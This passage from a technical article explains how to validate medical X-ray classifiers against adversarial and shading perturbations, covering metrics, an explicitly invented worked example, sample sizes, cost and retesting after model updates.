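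Sensitivity and specificity under attack are more useful to a hospital. If τ is the operating threshold, sensitivity under attack is

$$\frac{\text{sick films whose lowest score found by the attack is still above } \tau}{\text{all sick films}}$$

Specificity under attack is the share of healthy films for which the highest score the attack finds is still below τ. The test needs separate attack runs to lower the scores of diseased films and to raise the scores of healthy ones.

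Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, show why a validation test should count missed disease and false alarms separately. They attacked a classifier that labels chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Accuracy on 150 films fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. Of the 50 COVID-19 films, 36 kept the right label, 13 were labelled as other pneumonia and only one was labelled normal. The number of normal films labelled correctly fell from 39 of 50 to 21. In a clinic that sends every abnormal film to a doctor, the attack would have caused many false alarms but hidden very little COVID-19.

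The tester should also report the smallest change that flips each diagnosis:

$$s^*(x) = \min\{\,s : \text{some change of size } s \text{ moves the score of } x \text{ across } \tau\,\}$$

For shading, *s* can be the edge-to-edge gradient in per cent. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough to change the classifier's output, but a smaller change may also be enough.

Finally, radiologists should read the flipped films, mixed with unaltered ones. Pal and colleagues suggest structured scoring. The form could ask first for a diagnosis, then whether the reader would have the film taken again, and only then whether it looks altered. Readers should see each film's original in a different session. If a reader's diagnosis changes along with the classifier's, the shading may have created or hidden visible disease, and the film should be counted separately.

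### What FGSM and PGD leave out

The attack by Gabriel and Yusuf took a single gradient step. Accuracy was 62.0% at ε = 0.021 and 64.0% at 0.043. The larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so the attack was not finding the worst case. They found that Gaussian smoothing cut accuracy on attacked films from 61.3% to 34.7%, but reported no result for smoothing on unaltered films, so the filter alone may have caused much of the drop.

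*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) tested four small networks on seven medical datasets with FGSM, ten-step PGD and five ordinary faults, including a brightness and contrast adjustment. The main network kept 92% of its performance under the ordinary faults but only 23% under FGSM and 18% under PGD.

These experiments test unoptimised faults and optimised noise, but not optimised faults. All seven of Curl and colleagues' attacks also follow the gradient with no frequency limit. A classifier could do well in all three studies and still fail when a reversed detector produces shading in the wrong place. Pal and colleagues recommend adding clinically constrained attacks to the usual pixel attacks, and searching for shading that causes errors is a simple example.

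### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A manufacturer tests a pneumonia classifier on 300 films with pneumonia and 300 without. It trained the classifier on PGD images with ε = 4/255. Before testing, it sets minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 75% for specificity. The shading limit is a 33% gradient from edge to edge.

| Invented result | Sick films flagged | Sensitivity | Healthy films cleared | Specificity | Outcome |
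|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 276 | 92.0% | 255 | 85.0% | Baseline |
| Random static, ε = 4/255 | 275 | 91.7% | 254 | 84.7% | Pass |
| PGD, all frequencies, ε = 4/255 | 264 | 88.0% | 237 | 79.0% | Pass |
| Random shading, average | 267 | 89.0% | 246 | 82.0% | Pass |
| Random shading, worst of 100 per film | 240 | 80.0% | 216 | 72.0% | Fail |
| Optimised shading | 207 | 69.0% | 174 | 58.0% | Fail |

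A manufacturer that tested only with PGD would report that its product is robust. Optimised shading causes 69 new missed cases and 81 new false alarms, while an average random field causes 9 of each, so most of the harm comes from choosing the field. But trying 100 random fields does about half as much damage as the optimised attack, so an attacker would not need the model's weights to cause harm.

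The attack success rate is 28%, or 150 of the 531 films that the classifier originally got right. This rate doesn't show the effect on a clinic. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia, shading every film would raise missed cases from 8 to 31 and false alarms from 135 to 378.

Fewer than half the films flip, so the test can give a lower percentile of the smallest change needed to flip a film, but not the median. In this example, a tenth of the 531 films flip with a gradient of 14% or less.

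Three radiologists then read the 150 films on which the software's answer changed. By majority, they would retake 45 because of poor exposure, and they change their own diagnosis on another 12. They would neither retake the other 93 nor change their diagnosis, so the manufacturer should investigate those first.

### How many films

Suppose the shading attack had flipped the classifier's prediction on none of 300 films. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. For other sample sizes above about 30, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of films. With 50 films per class, as in Gabriel and Yusuf's study, seeing no failures in a class would still give an upper limit of almost 6% for that class.

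The limit applies only to the attack that the tester ran. Finding no failures under PGD doesn't limit the failure rate under shading, and finding none after 10 steps doesn't rule out failures after 1,000. The limit also assumes that the films are independent and come from the kind of patients and equipment the product will be used with. If the 300 films came from 100 patients and each patient's films tended to fail together, the limit would be closer to 3%.

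The tester needs enough sick films and enough healthy films, counted separately. At a sensitivity of 92%, the tester needs about 326 sick films to get 300 that the classifier flags correctly. The uncertainty is wider when some films fail. The hypothetical 69% sensitivity has a 95% interval of about 64% to 74%.

### Cost

A manufacturer can run the searches in hours. Testing 600 films with six searches (four limited to frequency bands, one with no frequency limit, and one for shading), at six sizes of change and 500 gradient computations each, takes 10.8 million gradient computations. A processor that handles 500 a second would finish in six hours. Large images or slow preprocessing would increase that time.

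The search would take far longer for a hospital without the model's weights. At 10,000 queries per film and one query per second, searching 600 films would take 69 days. The random shading control needs only 60,000 queries, or about 17 hours, so a hospital could run that part itself before buying a product.

Paying radiologists to read the films may cost more than the computing. If three radiologists each read 150 flipped and 150 unaltered films, they would make 900 readings, which would take 15 hours at a minute each. Collecting blank exposures from several detector models also takes time, though hospitals already make some for quality control.

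### Would attack tests distract from ordinary faults?

The main objection to adversarial testing is that manufacturers have limited time and ordinary equipment variation affects far more patients than attackers do. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 records for *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and point out that developers and validators create adversarial attacks, which do not arise in real clinical settings. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero likewise expect compact medical models to encounter variation in image acquisition more often than an adaptive attacker with full access to the model.

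There is good evidence that ordinary image faults matter. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes. It classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 62.8% and 76.8% for two kinds of brightness change and 40.2% for motion blur. A test that used only PGD could miss these weaknesses.

A shading test is much easier to justify than a PGD test, because its random fields already measure an ordinary fault. The optimised search reuses the same films, field model and limits, and adds only hours of computing. Xian and colleagues observe that tests based on realistic faults overlap with tests based on an attacker's limits, and smooth shading fits both.

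An optimised search also helps when there are too many conditions to try. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) uses adversarial examples to measure the robustness of software that judges CT image quality, because validation under all relevant conditions is unfeasible. A search over shading fields can find a bad combination of field and patient that a sample of ten scanners would miss. The manufacturer could then check whether any detector produces a similar field.

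A shading test does not replace checks for blur, grain, poor positioning or unfamiliar patients. It would have missed motion blur, the worst fault in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If a manufacturer can run only one robustness test for ordinary use, it should test for the faults that its hospitals report most often, which may not include shading.

### Retesting after updates

A new version of a classifier can be better on average but worse for particular patients. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven adversarially trained networks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. When they replaced one network with another that was more robust overall, 2% to 6% of the photographs became vulnerable to an attack that the old network had resisted. If the same happened to a medical classifier tested on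 300 films of sick patients, 6 to 18 of the films would become vulnerable, even if the classifier's overall robustness improved.

Updates that aim only at accuracy can make a network more vulnerable to attack. In one case, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned a robust network to keep the previous version's correct answers on unaltered images. Its error on those images fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, but its error under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. A hospital that tested the update only on unaltered images would have missed the increase in error under attack.

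The manufacturer should compute new attacks for each version of the product and compare the results film by film. Replaying the old perturbations isn't enough, because they were computed for the old weights. Some films should stay out of every earlier test, so that developers can't gradually tune the product to the test set.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* holds that validation must track the complete deployed configuration as it changes, not just when the weights are updated. A new resizing routine, window setting or brand of detector can change which smooth perturbations reach the classifier. A new operating threshold is easier to check. If each attack continues after the diagnosis flips and records the most extreme score it finds, the manufacturer can calculate sensitivity and specificity at another threshold without rerunning the attacks.
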